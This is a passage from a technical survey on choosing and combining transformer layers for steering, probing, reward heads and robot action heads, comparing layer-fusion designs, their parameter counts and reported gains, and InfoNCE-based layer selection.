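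The result is different when the goal is a single word. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, towards particular answers in arithmetic, geography and three other kinds of task. Layers 22 to 24 worked best. Steering at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer had no effect. This task needs only a direct push towards the target word, which the residual stream carries to the output without much further processing.

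Steering at the top layer, layer 25, still worked badly in the cases reported. It achieved 0.1% of the best layer's effect for geography and slightly reduced the target's probability for arithmetic. The derivation above doesn't explain this, because a fixed shift towards the right word should still raise its probability. Billa suggests that Gemma's final layer has an unusual structure, so the result may not hold for other models.

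A study that tests only one layer can therefore easily miss an effect. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also notes that steering can look unreliable at a fixed layer even when it works well at another.

### Whether the best layer to read is the best to steer

Wang, Dang and colleagues compared their sweep with linear probes for emotion, and repeated the comparison on two other models.

| Model | Layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer |
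|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

They conclude that choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy is a mistake. They report that steering in the middle of Qwen was 26 times stronger than at layer 27, but this compares steering four layers with steering one. Steering layer 18 alone was about seven times stronger than steering layer 27, in a test with only 30 prompts and wide error bars.

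The distance between the probing and steering peaks also overstates how much the two measures disagree. Qwen's probe reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, so it was nearly as accurate at the best layer for steering as at its own best layer. Across layers, probe accuracy and steering strength correlated at 0.36 to 0.55 in the three models. The position of MiniCPM's steering peak means little, because even steering four layers at once had no clear effect on joy in that model.

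Hundia and colleagues found that a different measure of readability predicts the best steering layer quite well. They project the training examples onto the steering vector and compute

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the examples with and without the behaviour. On multiple-choice questions about five behaviours in three models, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 83% of the best possible gain. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97%. In Gemma-2-9B, for instance, steering at layer 21 raised the share of answers that preferred a small immediate reward from 24% to 98%. The rule did worse for hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where it reached 48%, compared with 80% at the best layer.

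In longer, free-form answers, the median was 89% when the vector came from an average over all the answer's tokens, but only 33% when it came from the last token. Reward heads usually take their input from the last token, so the geometry of that input may be a poor guide for choosing a steering layer.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Probe accuracy hits a ceiling once the examples are easy to separate, so many layers can look equally good. Hundia and colleagues' $d'$ keeps rising as the groups move further apart, and it measures separation along the same direction that the intervention uses. Their sweep also left out the lowest layers, where probe accuracy and the effect of steering can differ greatly. In Billa's experiments, a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering the early layers had no effect.

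A good steering layer seems to need both a readable direction and enough layers above it to act on the change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* follows this reasoning, and takes its vector from the middle of the range of layers where its probe is accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues turned the idea into a formula,

$$\text{effect}(l) \propto \max(0,\ \text{accuracy}(l)-\theta)\times\max(0,\ L_{\max}-l-\tau)$$

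where $L_{\max}$ is the number of the top layer. It found the best layer exactly in Qwen and missed by one layer in Phi-4, but by nine in MiniCPM. They fitted the two thresholds $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each model, so the two successes are weak evidence.

Premise 4 seems right for steering, since a vector usually works better when added somewhat below the top layer. But much of that advantage comes from the later layers processing the change, and a reward head can't use the layers above the one it reads. Successful steering at layer 20 is therefore poor evidence that a reward head should read layer 20.

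### Reinforcement learning inside the network

Steering can also be part of training. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict the actions of agents that visit coloured locations in a given order. One set of agents moved through a grid, and the other controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The training data had no labels for the agents' current goals, but in the grid task a linear probe could read the goal from the hidden state. The probe's performance improved up to layer 4 of 6 and stayed strong through the last layer.

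The researchers then froze the model and trained one controller for each goal, which changes the state at a chosen layer by

$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + U\,h_t^{(l)}$$

where $U$ is a low-rank matrix. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this change depends on the current state. Switching the controllers on in the right order let the model complete longer sequences of goals than it had seen in training. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though the goal was just as readable near the top. The researchers' explanation is that several layers are needed to turn a goal into individual movements.

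Next, they replaced the hand-picked controllers with a second network, the metacontroller, which learns without goal labels. It produces a short code $z_t$ that determines $U$, and a switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 decides when to change it:

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

Here $\tilde z_t$ is a newly proposed code. When the switch $\beta_t$ is near 0, the current controller stays active. After training, $\beta_t$ stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to 1 almost exactly when the agent's goal changed.

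In the final step, called internal RL, reinforcement learning chooses these codes instead of individual actions. The model gets a reward only after completing a sequence of goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's actions failed because random sampling produced a successful sequence only about once in a million attempts. Internal RL reached a high success rate on both tasks, while none of the alternatives learned within a million episodes.

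This is strong evidence that a mid-depth state can be a good place to act during training, at least in small models on simple tasks. It doesn't show that an intermediate layer gives a better reward signal, because the reward still came from the environment. It also doesn't show that the choice of layer made internal RL succeed, because Kobayashi and colleagues compared layers only for the controllers trained with goal labels. Holding each controller over many steps was essential, since reinforcement learning failed when they forced the metacontroller to switch at every step, even though the controller still acted on the middle of the network.

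## Ways of combining layers, from weighted averages to layer attention

The best layer to read varies between models, tasks and kinds of probe, so a developer often can't know it in advance. Layer fusion avoids the need to choose one layer by combining the hidden states or scores of several. Designs range from a plain average to added networks with hundreds of millions of weights.

Here $h_l$ is layer $l$'s state at the token the head uses, and the output is a single score $r$, as in a reward model. The parameter counts below cover only the fusion and the head, for a backbone with 32 layers and width 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B.

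### Fixed weights

A head on one chosen layer computes $r = w^\top h_l + b$, which takes 4,097 parameters. Replacing $h_l$ with the plain mean of all the layers adds none. A more flexible version learns one weight per layer:

$$\bar h = \gamma\sum_{l=1}^{L} s_l\,h_l, \qquad s_l = \frac{e^{\omega_l}}{\sum_k e^{\omega_k}}$$

With the overall scale $\gamma$, that makes 4,130 parameters. ELMo, a language model that Peters and colleagues introduced in 2018, made this design well known. ELMo was a recurrent network, not a transformer, and each task learned its own weights for the model's three layers.

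These weights are the same for every text. In a residual stream they are also less flexible than they look, because each state already contains everything the layers below it wrote. If $c_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, then

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} s_l\,h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{l\ge k}s_l\Big)c_k$$

The factor in front of $c_k$ never increases with $k$. In a plain mean of 32 layers, the first layer's addition is multiplied by 1 and the last layer's by 1/32. Averaging therefore shrinks what the top layers add, which is useful if premise 2 is right. But positive weights cannot isolate layer 20's addition, because that requires subtracting layer 19's state from layer 20's.

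### A separate reader for each layer

Concatenation joins all the states into one long vector and puts a linear head on top. This gives each layer its own reading direction:

$$r = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l^\top h_l + b$$

It has 131,073 parameters and can subtract one layer from another. Suppose a middle layer stores only the bit $a$ from the earlier example, and the last layer stores $s = a + 0.01b$. A linear head on either layer alone can't recover $b$, but a head on both can compute $100(s-a) = b$, though a little noise would still ruin the result. The weights are again the same for every text.

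Some versions produce a fused vector instead of a score. In *Depth-Wise Attention (DWAtt)*, ElNokrashy, AlKhamissi and Diab (2022) multiply each state by its own $d\times d$ matrix and add the results, which takes 537 million parameters at this size. If the head is linear, the matrices add no expressive power, because $w^\top W_l$ is another vector of 4,096 numbers.

*Vertical Fusion* (Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues, 2026) passes the concatenated states through a nonlinear network that compresses them to 256 numbers. An extra loss term discourages correlations between those numbers. Such a network could learn to use layer 20 only when layer 30 shows some feature, which no linear reader can do. With the same hidden widths, it would have about 271 million parameters here, nearly all in the first matrix.

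Averaging scores instead of vectors means training one head per layer and taking the mean of their outputs, which requires 131,104 parameters. With linear heads, the result is a special case of concatenation, but each head is trained to predict the label by itself, so the heads never learn to subtract one layer from another. The scores also need a common scale, or the layer with the widest range will dominate the average. LAGER, a method for language-model judges, combines layers at the level of scores.

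### Layer attention with a learned query

Layer attention lets the weights depend on the text. In its simplest form, a learned vector $q$, the query, gives each layer a relevance score:

$$e_l = q^\top h_l, \qquad a_l = \frac{e^{e_l}}{\sum_k e^{e_k}}, \qquad r = \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l\,(w^\top h_l) + b$$

This takes 8,193 parameters. Suppose we fuse layers 16, 24 and 32 of a 32-layer model, with $b = 0$:

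| Layer | Relevance $e_l$ | $e^{e_l}$ | Weight $a_l$ | Readout $w^\top h_l$ | Weight × readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The fused readout is 0.56, compared with 0.37 for the plain mean and 0.1 for the last layer alone. If another text had the same readouts but the relevance of layers 16 and 24 were swapped, the fused readout would be 0.32, whereas fixed weights would produce the same value for both texts.

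Training adjusts the relevance scores through the derivative

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial e_l} = a_l\,(w^\top h_l + b - r)$$

which is 0.15 for layer 24 and −0.06 for layer 32. If the score should have been higher, training raises the relevance of layer 24 and lowers that of the other two. A single attention head of this kind can't subtract, because its output always lies between the lowest and highest readout. It also reads every layer along the same direction $w$.

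*Beyond the Final Layer* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger version for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It takes the state of a special summary token and the average state of the patches from each layer. Each of several attention heads has its own key, query and value matrices, and an output matrix combines their results. Different heads can therefore read different directions, and their results can be subtracted as well as added.

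Their formula for the parameter count gives about 134 million at width 4,096, regardless of the number of layers. Many of these parameters are redundant after training. The query is the same for every input, so each head's key and query matrices can be combined into a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

### A query from the last layer

In DWAtt, the last layer's state determines the weights:

$$q = 1 + \mathrm{elu}\big(h_L + f_Q(h_L)\big), \qquad a_l = \mathrm{softmax}_l\,(q^\top k_l), \qquad \bar h = h_L + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(f_l(h_l)\big)$$

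The elu function leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones to between −1 and 0. Each $f$ is a small nonlinear network with a hidden layer half as wide as the model. The key $k_l$ depends only on the layer's number. Since every layer has its own network, the total is about 554 million parameters.

DWAtt's query changes with the text, but an intermediate layer's content doesn't affect its own weight. If layer 20 contains evidence of an error that can't be read from the last layer, DWAtt can't give layer 20 more weight in response. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the last layer obscures such information. DWAtt also always adds the last layer's state in full, which makes it a cautious extension of the usual head.

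### Layers as nodes of a graph

Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Predictions via Inter-Layer Structural Encoders*, object that DWAtt gives the last layer a special role. Their design treats every layer alike. It averages each layer's states over all tokens, assigns the averages to the nodes of a graph at random, and lets neighbouring nodes exchange messages:

$$m_v = \sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)} M(x_v, x_u), \qquad x_v \leftarrow U(x_v, m_v)$$

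Here $x_v$ is the vector at node $v$, $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions. After one or two rounds, the encoder pools the layer nodes into a single vector for the head.

Their main version, the Cayley-Encoder, takes its graph from group theory. The nodes are the $2\times2$ matrices of whole numbers modulo $n$ with determinant 1. Multiplying a node by each of four fixed matrices gives its four neighbours, yet a short path connects any two nodes. For 32 layers, the smallest graph that fits has 48 nodes. The 16 spare nodes start as zeros and only pass messages.

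The encoder shrinks the vectors to 256 numbers, so it needs only 1.18 million parameters for Llama3-8B. It can represent nonlinear interactions between layers, but it can distinguish layers only by the content of their vectors. In two rounds of communication, a message travels at most two edges, so each node receives information from at most 16 of the other 47, and only the final pooling combines all the layers.

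| Design | Parameters | Weights depend on the text | Can subtract layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen layer | 4,097 | No | No |
| Plain mean | 4,097 | No | No |
| Learned scalar weights | 4,130 | No | No |
| Average of per-layer scores | 131,104 | No | Not by training |
| Concatenation, linear head | 131,073 | No | Yes |
| Concatenation, nonlinear network | 271 million | In effect | Yes |
| Learned query, simplest form | 8,193 | Yes | No |
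| Learned query, several heads | 134 million | Yes | Yes |
| DWAtt | 554 million | Yes, through the last layer | Yes |
| Cayley-Encoder | 1.18 million | In effect | Yes |

### What the reported gains compare

Ciernik and colleagues tested their method on 20 image datasets with nine frozen models. On average, it scored 5.5 percentage points higher than a linear probe on the last layer's summary token. That baseline is weak, because the method reads more tokens and has a more complex reader as well as more layers. Averaging their results for the other probes over the same datasets helps to separate these effects:

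| States the probe reads | Layers | Reader | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token and patch average | Last | Linear | 1.3 points |
| Summary token and patch average | Last | Attention | 1.8 points |
| Summary token and patch average | All | Linear | 3.8 points |
| Summary token and patch average | All | Attention | 5.5 points |
| Every token | Last | Attention | 5.3 points |

With the same attention reader and the same two vectors per layer, using all the layers adds 3.7 points. But attention over every token of the last layer does nearly as well as fusing all the layers, so much of the information missing from the last layer's summary token is still available in that layer's other tokens. The two approaches do well on different datasets, and a probe that read every token at four depths beat both on the four datasets where the researchers tried it. None of these image models learned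 by predicting the next token, so the gains provide little evidence for or against premise 1.

Di Salvo and colleagues include a better control, a network of the same kind that takes only the last layer as input. On 16 image datasets, with a 12-layer model, their network averaged 91.4%, compared with 90.7% for the control and 89.5% for the best single-layer probe. The lower layers therefore account for only 0.7 points of the 1.9-point gain over the probe. Even 0.7 may slightly overstate their contribution, because the control's first matrix is a twelfth of the size. The lower layers helped most with traffic signs (4.3 points) and aircraft models (4.2 points), and made almost no difference on datasets where accuracy was already near its ceiling.

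Combining per-layer predictions worked less well. Averaging the layers' probabilities gave 88.4%, learning a fixed weight for each layer's prediction gave 89.7%, and majority voting gave only 65.3%, since many early layers predict poorly. At least one lower layer was right in 18% to 76% of the cases the last layer got wrong, but one can't know in advance which layer will be right. These percentages are also less impressive in a task with two classes, where any layer that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right.

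For language models, Ulanovski and colleagues report improvements of up to 44% in accuracy. They compared methods on five text-classification tasks, such as identifying what a bank customer wants, and eight sentence-similarity tasks. Their classification results for Llama3-8B average out as follows:

| Reader | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 60.3% |
| Best single layer | 64.9% |
| Learned scalar weights | 57.6% |
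| Small network on the last layer | 84.0% |
| DWAtt, with vectors shrunk to 256 numbers | 84.4% |
| Cayley-Encoder | 88.1% |

The Cayley-Encoder beats the plain last layer by about 28 points, but a small network trained on the last layer already gains 24 of those. The remaining 4 points are a better estimate of what the other layers add. A similar network on the best single layer would also be a useful comparison, but the one tested averaged only 43%, well below the 65% for that layer without it, so something probably went wrong in its training.

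The choice of graph matters little for classification. A random graph with four neighbours per node was about as accurate as the Cayley graph in most cases, and more accurate in 6 of 15. For sentence similarity, the Cayley graph did better in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The similarity tasks also test how well a trained encoder transfers, because the researchers trained it on one dataset and applied it to seven others. The Cayley-Encoder did better than Llama3-8B's unmodified last layer on six of the seven. On the other, which contains pairs of biomedical sentences, the encoder's correlation with human ratings was only 0.55, compared with 0.67 for the last layer. A fusion module can therefore overfit to the kind of text it trained on, which is a risk for reward models.

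### Overfitting with few labels

ElNokrashy and colleagues kept a 24-layer RoBERTa model frozen and varied the amount of training data for a task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. With 8 examples per class, concatenation learned quickly but DWAtt did not. With 128 per class, DWAtt scored 1.6 points higher than concatenation and 5.3 points higher than adding two transformer layers on top of the last layer. These are each method's best development-set scores during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

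More data does not always favour the more complex method. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-layer Representation Fusion for Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models from scratch and fused the layers of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. The figures show the change in BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations:

| Fusion method | German–English, 160,000 sentence pairs | Chinese–English, 1.85 million sentence pairs |
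|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | +0.04 | +0.31 |
| Concatenation and a small network | +0.64 | −0.86 |
| Layer attention | +0.73 (six heads) | −1.49 (four heads) |

The Chinese–English model was also deeper, with six encoder layers instead of three, so the amount of data is not the only difference. Ciernik and colleagues saw overfitting on a set of 262,144 tissue images, where attention over all layers gained 2.9 points and plain concatenation gained 5.3. They suspect the large number of training steps contributed to the overfitting.

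### Normalising, pooling and storage

Hidden states usually get longer towards the top of a transformer. If layer 32's vector is ten times as long as layer 16's, their plain mean points almost entirely in layer 32's direction. Ciernik and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1 before fusing, and DWAtt normalises each layer's contribution after its small network. Rescaling discards any information in the length, and the difference between neighbouring layers' rescaled vectors is no longer exactly what one layer added.

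Pooling over tokens can come before or after fusion. With fixed layer weights, averaging over tokens gives the same result in either order. With layer attention, the order matters because pooling first gives the whole text one set of layer weights, while fusing first gives each token its own. Averaging over tokens can also weaken a local signal, since one token in 200 that reveals a mistake contributes only 0.5% of the average.

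*Towards Improved Sentence Representations Using Token Graphs* addresses this problem by connecting similar tokens in a graph, and reports over 97% accuracy on a test where 90% of the tokens were random distractors. Ulanovski and colleagues extended their own graph to one node per token per layer. In Gemma2-2B, emotion recognition accuracy rose from 69.6% to 89.7%, a much bigger gain than most changes to the fusion method produced. A standard reward head avoids averaging by reading only the last token, but this requires the backbone to have already collected the evidence there.

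Storage depends mostly on the number of tokens. At 16 bits per number, one token's states from all 32 layers take up 262 kilobytes. For 100,000 answers, storing only the last token's states takes 26 gigabytes for all layers, or 0.8 gigabytes for the last layer alone. Storing every token of 1,000-token answers would take 26 terabytes. A system can avoid this storage by recomputing the states each time, and with fixed weights it needs only a running sum. However, any fusion that includes the last layer requires running the whole network, while a head on layer 20 can skip the 12 layers above it.

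Reading frozen states still takes much less training time than fine-tuning. In the image experiments, attention over all layers took 5 minutes to train on average, and fine-tuning the whole model took 185 minutes.

### Why learned weights do not show where information lies

*Revealing Task-Dependent Layer Relevance via Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion* presents layer attention as a tool for investigating the network, and concludes from the learned weights that the best depth depends on the task. In Ciernik and colleagues' experiments, attention moved towards intermediate layers for satellite images and facial expressions, and towards the last layers for ordinary photographs.

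A layer's weight doesn't always reflect its influence, though. If one layer has weight 0.9 and a vector of length 10, and another has weight 0.1 and a vector of length 100, they contribute vectors of length 9 and 10. Rescaling fixes this, but a layer with a large weight can still have a readout near zero.

Neighbouring layers also hold much of the same information. If layers 20 and 21 have nearly identical states, any split of a combined weight of 0.6 between them gives nearly the same score, so the data can't determine the split. Training may arrive at one more or less by chance. In the derivative given earlier, the update to each layer's weight is proportional to its current value, so a weight that happens to start small changes slowly and may stay small.

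Separate probes on each layer are better evidence than attention weights. Ciernik and colleagues found that such probes could be most accurate at layers 6 to 8 of 12 for satellite images and traffic signs, which supports what the weights suggest about satellite images.

Another test is to leave layers out and retrain the reader. When Di Salvo and colleagues fused only the upper half of their model's layers, average accuracy on nine datasets fell by 0.3 points, from 85.6% to 85.3%. It fell by 0.9 points when they kept every second layer instead. But this test measures only what a layer adds to the others. If two layers hold the same information, leaving out either one doesn't lower accuracy.

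## Whether combining layers beats choosing the best one

Fusion can do worse than the best single layer, even though a head that reads several layers can often imitate a head that reads just one of them. The head has to learn from limited data which layers to rely on, and poor layers can make its predictions worse. Liu and colleagues, whose robot experiments came up earlier, compared fusion with a single-layer head at every layer and proved a theorem about how much fusion could add.

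### What a set of layers can add

Let $C$ be a set of layers whose shallowest member is layer $m$, and let $S^{(C)}$ be the list of their hidden states at every token. For any label $Z$,

$$I(Z;S^{(C)}) = I(Z;S^{(m)})$$

The proof applies the data-processing inequality in both directions. Every higher layer computes a fixed function of the states below it, so $S^{(m)}$ determines the whole list, and the list cannot have more information about $Z$ than $S^{(m)}$ does. But $S^{(m)}$ is also in the list, so it cannot have more information about $Z$ than the list does.

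Fusing layers 8, 16 and 24 therefore gives exactly the information in layer 8. The proof does not cover a head that uses only the last token's state at each layer, because that token's state at layer 16 also depends on the other tokens' states at layer 8. Fusion still can't add information in that case, because the last token's state at each layer almost surely identifies the whole prompt.

Combining layers can still make information easier to use. Suppose layer 10 has the bits $a$ and $b$ in separate coordinates, layer 20 has only their product $ab$, and the target is $b + ab$. A linear head can read $b$ only from layer 10 and $ab$ only from layer 20, so it needs both layers to compute the target exactly, even though layer 10 has all the information.

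### Fusion against the best single layer in robot policies

In the experiment, a frozen vision-language model reads two camera images and an instruction. Its hidden states go to an action head, a separate network that outputs the robot's next 16 movements. Liu and colleagues used three backbones: Cosmos-Reason2-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, with 28 layers each, and ABot-Pretrain, a 36-layer model already trained on robot data. They tested the policies on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO with 40 tasks and CALVIN with 27. For the single-layer baseline, they trained a new action head on every layer of every backbone with three random seeds, a total of 552 runs.

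They tested three fusion methods from earlier robot projects. VLA-Adapter connects each of eight attention blocks in the action head to a different layer. BEHAVIOR, from the winning entry in a robotics challenge, gives each block a learned mixture of eight layers. APT feeds 16 layers into the head one after another through learned gates. They tried each method separately with the layers that had scored best on their own, with evenly spaced layers, and with the deepest layers. Across three backbones and two benchmarks, this made 54 configurations, each again run with three seeds.

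Fusion lost to the best single layer in 47 of the 54. Averaged over the six pairs of backbone and benchmark, the differences in success rate, in percentage points, were:

| Fusion method | Best-scoring layers | Evenly spaced layers | Deepest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | −4.3 | −16.8 | −17.1 |
| BEHAVIOR | −5.0 | −12.2 | −20.6 |
| APT | −2.6 | −6.3 | +1.9 |

The deepest sets often leave out the useful layers, so their poor results are weak evidence against fusion. The best-scoring sets are a fairer test because they always include the best single layer. Fusion still did worse than that layer alone in 17 of those 18 cases. BEHAVIOR could have matched the single-layer policy by putting all its weight on that one layer in every block, so its 5-point deficit must come from what it learned in training. VLA-Adapter could not have done this because each of its blocks has to read a different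 layer.

APT accounts for five of the seven exceptions, including a lead of 20.7 points on CALVIN with ABot-Pretrain. But APT also uses a different action head, so Liu and colleagues tested the head without fusion by giving it 16 copies of the same layer. With ABot-Pretrain on CALVIN, APT's head with a repeated layer beat the standard head at every depth, and the best repeated layer beat all three fused versions. The new head therefore explains the gain, at least in the setting where it was largest. In the two exceptions that don't involve APT, fusion led by 0.2 points or less.

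Liu and colleagues' explanation of why fusion rarely wins, which is based on their theorem, isn't very convincing. If information determined success, a fused policy should do as well as its shallowest layer. But the differences between the two ranged from −10 to +60 points, and fusion did worse in 26 of the 54 configurations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem ignores how easily the action head can decode the states, and these results suggest that ease of decoding matters a great deal.

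### Noise between training runs

Studies of robot policies disagree about which layers to read. GR00T N1 reported that a middle layer worked better than the last one, ABot-M0 reported the opposite, and VLA-Adapter found that fusing layers worked better than any single layer it tested. Liu and colleagues point out that all of these studies trained each configuration only once. In VLA-Adapter's comparison, the best single layer led the next best by just 1.4 points.

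Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. At the best layer, the standard deviation of Liu and colleagues' success rates across seeds ranged from 0.3 to 5.3 points, depending on the setting. If two equally good designs each have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times 3\approx 4.2$ points. With Cosmos on LIBERO, APT on the best-scoring layers beat the best single layer by 2.9 points with one seed and lost by 6.6 with another. BEHAVIOR with evenly spaced layers of ABot-Pretrain scored 43.4%, 98.0% and 55.2% on LIBERO with its three seeds.

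Three seeds are still few, and only one configuration showed a statistically significant advantage in a test that required fusion to beat every individual layer. That configuration was APT on ABot-Pretrain's deepest layers, evaluated on CALVIN. The non-significant results leave open whether fusion is better or worse.

The comparison also favours the single layer because Liu and colleagues, as they acknowledge, picked the best layer using the same test results they reported for it. This is the same selection effect seen in the text-embedding results. If ten layers near the peak were equally good and scores had a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, it would add about 2.7 points to the best layer's score. VLA-Adapter and BEHAVIOR trailed the single layer by 4.6 points on average when they fused the best-scoring layers, so the true gap may be only about 2 points.

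*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing its layer on validation data. The full curve of scores across layers also helps show whether the choice is stable. In this paper, scores were high from about layer 16 to layer 23, so the chosen layer, 19, was not an isolated peak.

### How far the result carries over

Other robot models also suggest that a few well-chosen layers are enough. MolmoBot's action head normally reads all 36 layers of its backbone. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), a version that read only layers 23 to 25, counting from 0, succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the original and 45.6% for a version that read only layer 24. The choice of layer mattered far more than the number of layers. After the same short retraining from the original model, the success rate was 44.5%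 with layer 24 and 17.8% with layer 12. On a real robot, another model did about as well with 3 of its 18 layers as with all of them, succeeding in 67 and 64 of 100 trials respectively.

In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) compared sets of layers in a 40-layer model that has no separate image encoder. With the backbone frozen, the first 28 layers gave a success rate of 94.9%, 28 layers spread over the whole depth gave 90.9%, and the last 28 gave 86.7%. The first 14 layers alone reached 93.6%. The order changed when they trained the backbone too. The model does all its visual processing in those 40 layers, which may be why its early layers are so useful for control. The study had no single-layer baseline, so the results show that the choice of layers matters, but not whether combining layers beats using the best one.

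Plain averaging has had similar results outside robotics. Wang, Isola and Cheung averaged the hidden states of Qwen3-14B's generated tokens over all layers, and found that the average agreed with image similarity about as well as the best single layer, but no better. *QProtFuse* (2026) compares the two approaches in a 33-layer protein model that retrieves proteins with similar properties. The best layer, between 15 and 30 depending on the task, beat the average on three of four tasks, each time by less than 1 point on a 100-point scale. Averaging is therefore useful to a developer who doesn't know the best layer, since it requires no search.

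Trained fusion has done better in classification, where both Di Salvo and colleagues and Ulanovski and colleagues found modest gains over a similar reader on the last layer. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) report larger gains in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* with LOES, a method that selects three or four layers and concatenates them. On seven text-classification tasks with ModernBERT, a 22-layer masked-word model, four selected layers averaged 64.9%, compared with 54.3% for the last layer and 56.3% for the last four.

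Most of that gain doesn't depend on careful selection. On the two tasks where Batra and colleagues also tried four random layers, the results were:

| Layers of ModernBERT | Scenario of a request | Topic of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 62.8% | 78.1% |
| Four random layers | 77.5% | 93.9% |
| Four layers chosen by LOES | 78.5% | 94.5% |

These are good results for fusion, but the main baseline is the last layer, so one well-chosen layer might have achieved much of the same gain.

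Frozen robot policies are a special case. Their action head is a 16-block transformer that reads every token, so it can do a lot of further processing on a single layer's output. A linear reward head on one token can't do this, and presumably has more to gain from combining several layers. The action head also has to produce a whole sequence of movements, and small errors can accumulate while the robot acts. The 47 losses are a strong reason not to assume that fusion helps, but they don't establish whether it helps reward models.

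### Choosing a layer cheaply

In Liu and colleagues' sweep, the deepest layer was never the best, but only three of the six best layers fell in the range premise 3 covers. Finding all six took about 756 GPU-hours because each layer needed its own action heads and simulated trials.

Their cheaper method is InfoNCE, the source of the mutual-information estimates mentioned earlier. For each layer, they train a small network to match actions to hidden states. It receives one action $a_i$ and the states $S_j$ from $N = 512$ examples, gives each pair a score $g$, and has to pick out the state that belongs with the action:

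$$\mathcal L = -\,\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{e^{g(S_i,a_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{g(S_j,a_i)}}\right]$$

The layer's rating is $\log N-\mathcal L$, measured on examples the network did not train on. Random guessing gives 0, and perfect matching gives $\log 512\approx6.24$ nats. The method selects the layer with the highest rating. This took about 58 GPU-hours over all six settings, and in each setting it used 9 to 33 times less compute than the full sweep.

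The regret of a choice is the number of percentage points by which its success rate falls short of the best layer's:

| Backbone and benchmark | Best layer | InfoNCE's choice | Regret of InfoNCE | Regret of deepest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, LIBERO | 15 of 28 | 10 | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen, LIBERO | 3 of 28 | 10 | 7.3 | 21.3 |
| ABot, LIBERO | 31 of 36 | 36 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cosmos, CALVIN | 11 of 28 | 11 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
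| Qwen, CALVIN | 16 of 28 | 14 | 2.2 | 28.7 |
| ABot, CALVIN | 12 of 36 | 20 | 8.8 | 17.2 |

InfoNCE's mean regret was 3.71 points, compared with 17.89 for the deepest layer. Fusing evenly spaced layers also requires no sweep, but with VLA-Adapter and BEHAVIOR it fell short by 14.5 points on average, or 8.8 without the two worst cases. Always using layer 16 would have given a mean regret of 3.28, slightly better than InfoNCE, and always using layer 15 would have given 3.50. Liu and colleagues found those two numbers in hindsight, from the full results, so they are optimistic. Their experiment does not rule out that a simple rule of starting near the middle might do nearly as well as InfoNCE.

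Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to use InfoNCE. They define one information-bottleneck objective for the matching task and another for predicting actions, and prove that both reward $I(S;A)$, the information the state $S$ carries about the action $A$, and penalise $I(S;X\mid A)$, its remaining information about the input $X$. But if different inputs get different states at every layer, as text prompts almost surely do, both quantities are the same at every layer, so the objectives can't rank the layers. The likelier reason is the one given earlier, that the rating also reflects how easily a network can extract the information.

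The matrix-based entropies from Skean and colleagues predicted which layers would succeed less reliably than InfoNCE did. Liu and colleagues compared each measure's ranking of the layers with their ranking by success rate, using a correlation that is 1 for identical order and −1 for reversed order. InfoNCE's correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.94. Entropy computed across a dataset, with one averaged vector per example, had a correlation of 0.77 for ABot-Pretrain on LIBERO and −0.83 for the same backbone on CALVIN, so always picking the layer with the highest entropy, or always the lowest, would have failed badly on one of them. Entropy computed across the tokens of each prompt had a negative correlation in all six settings, but the correlation ranged from −0.82 to −0.03.

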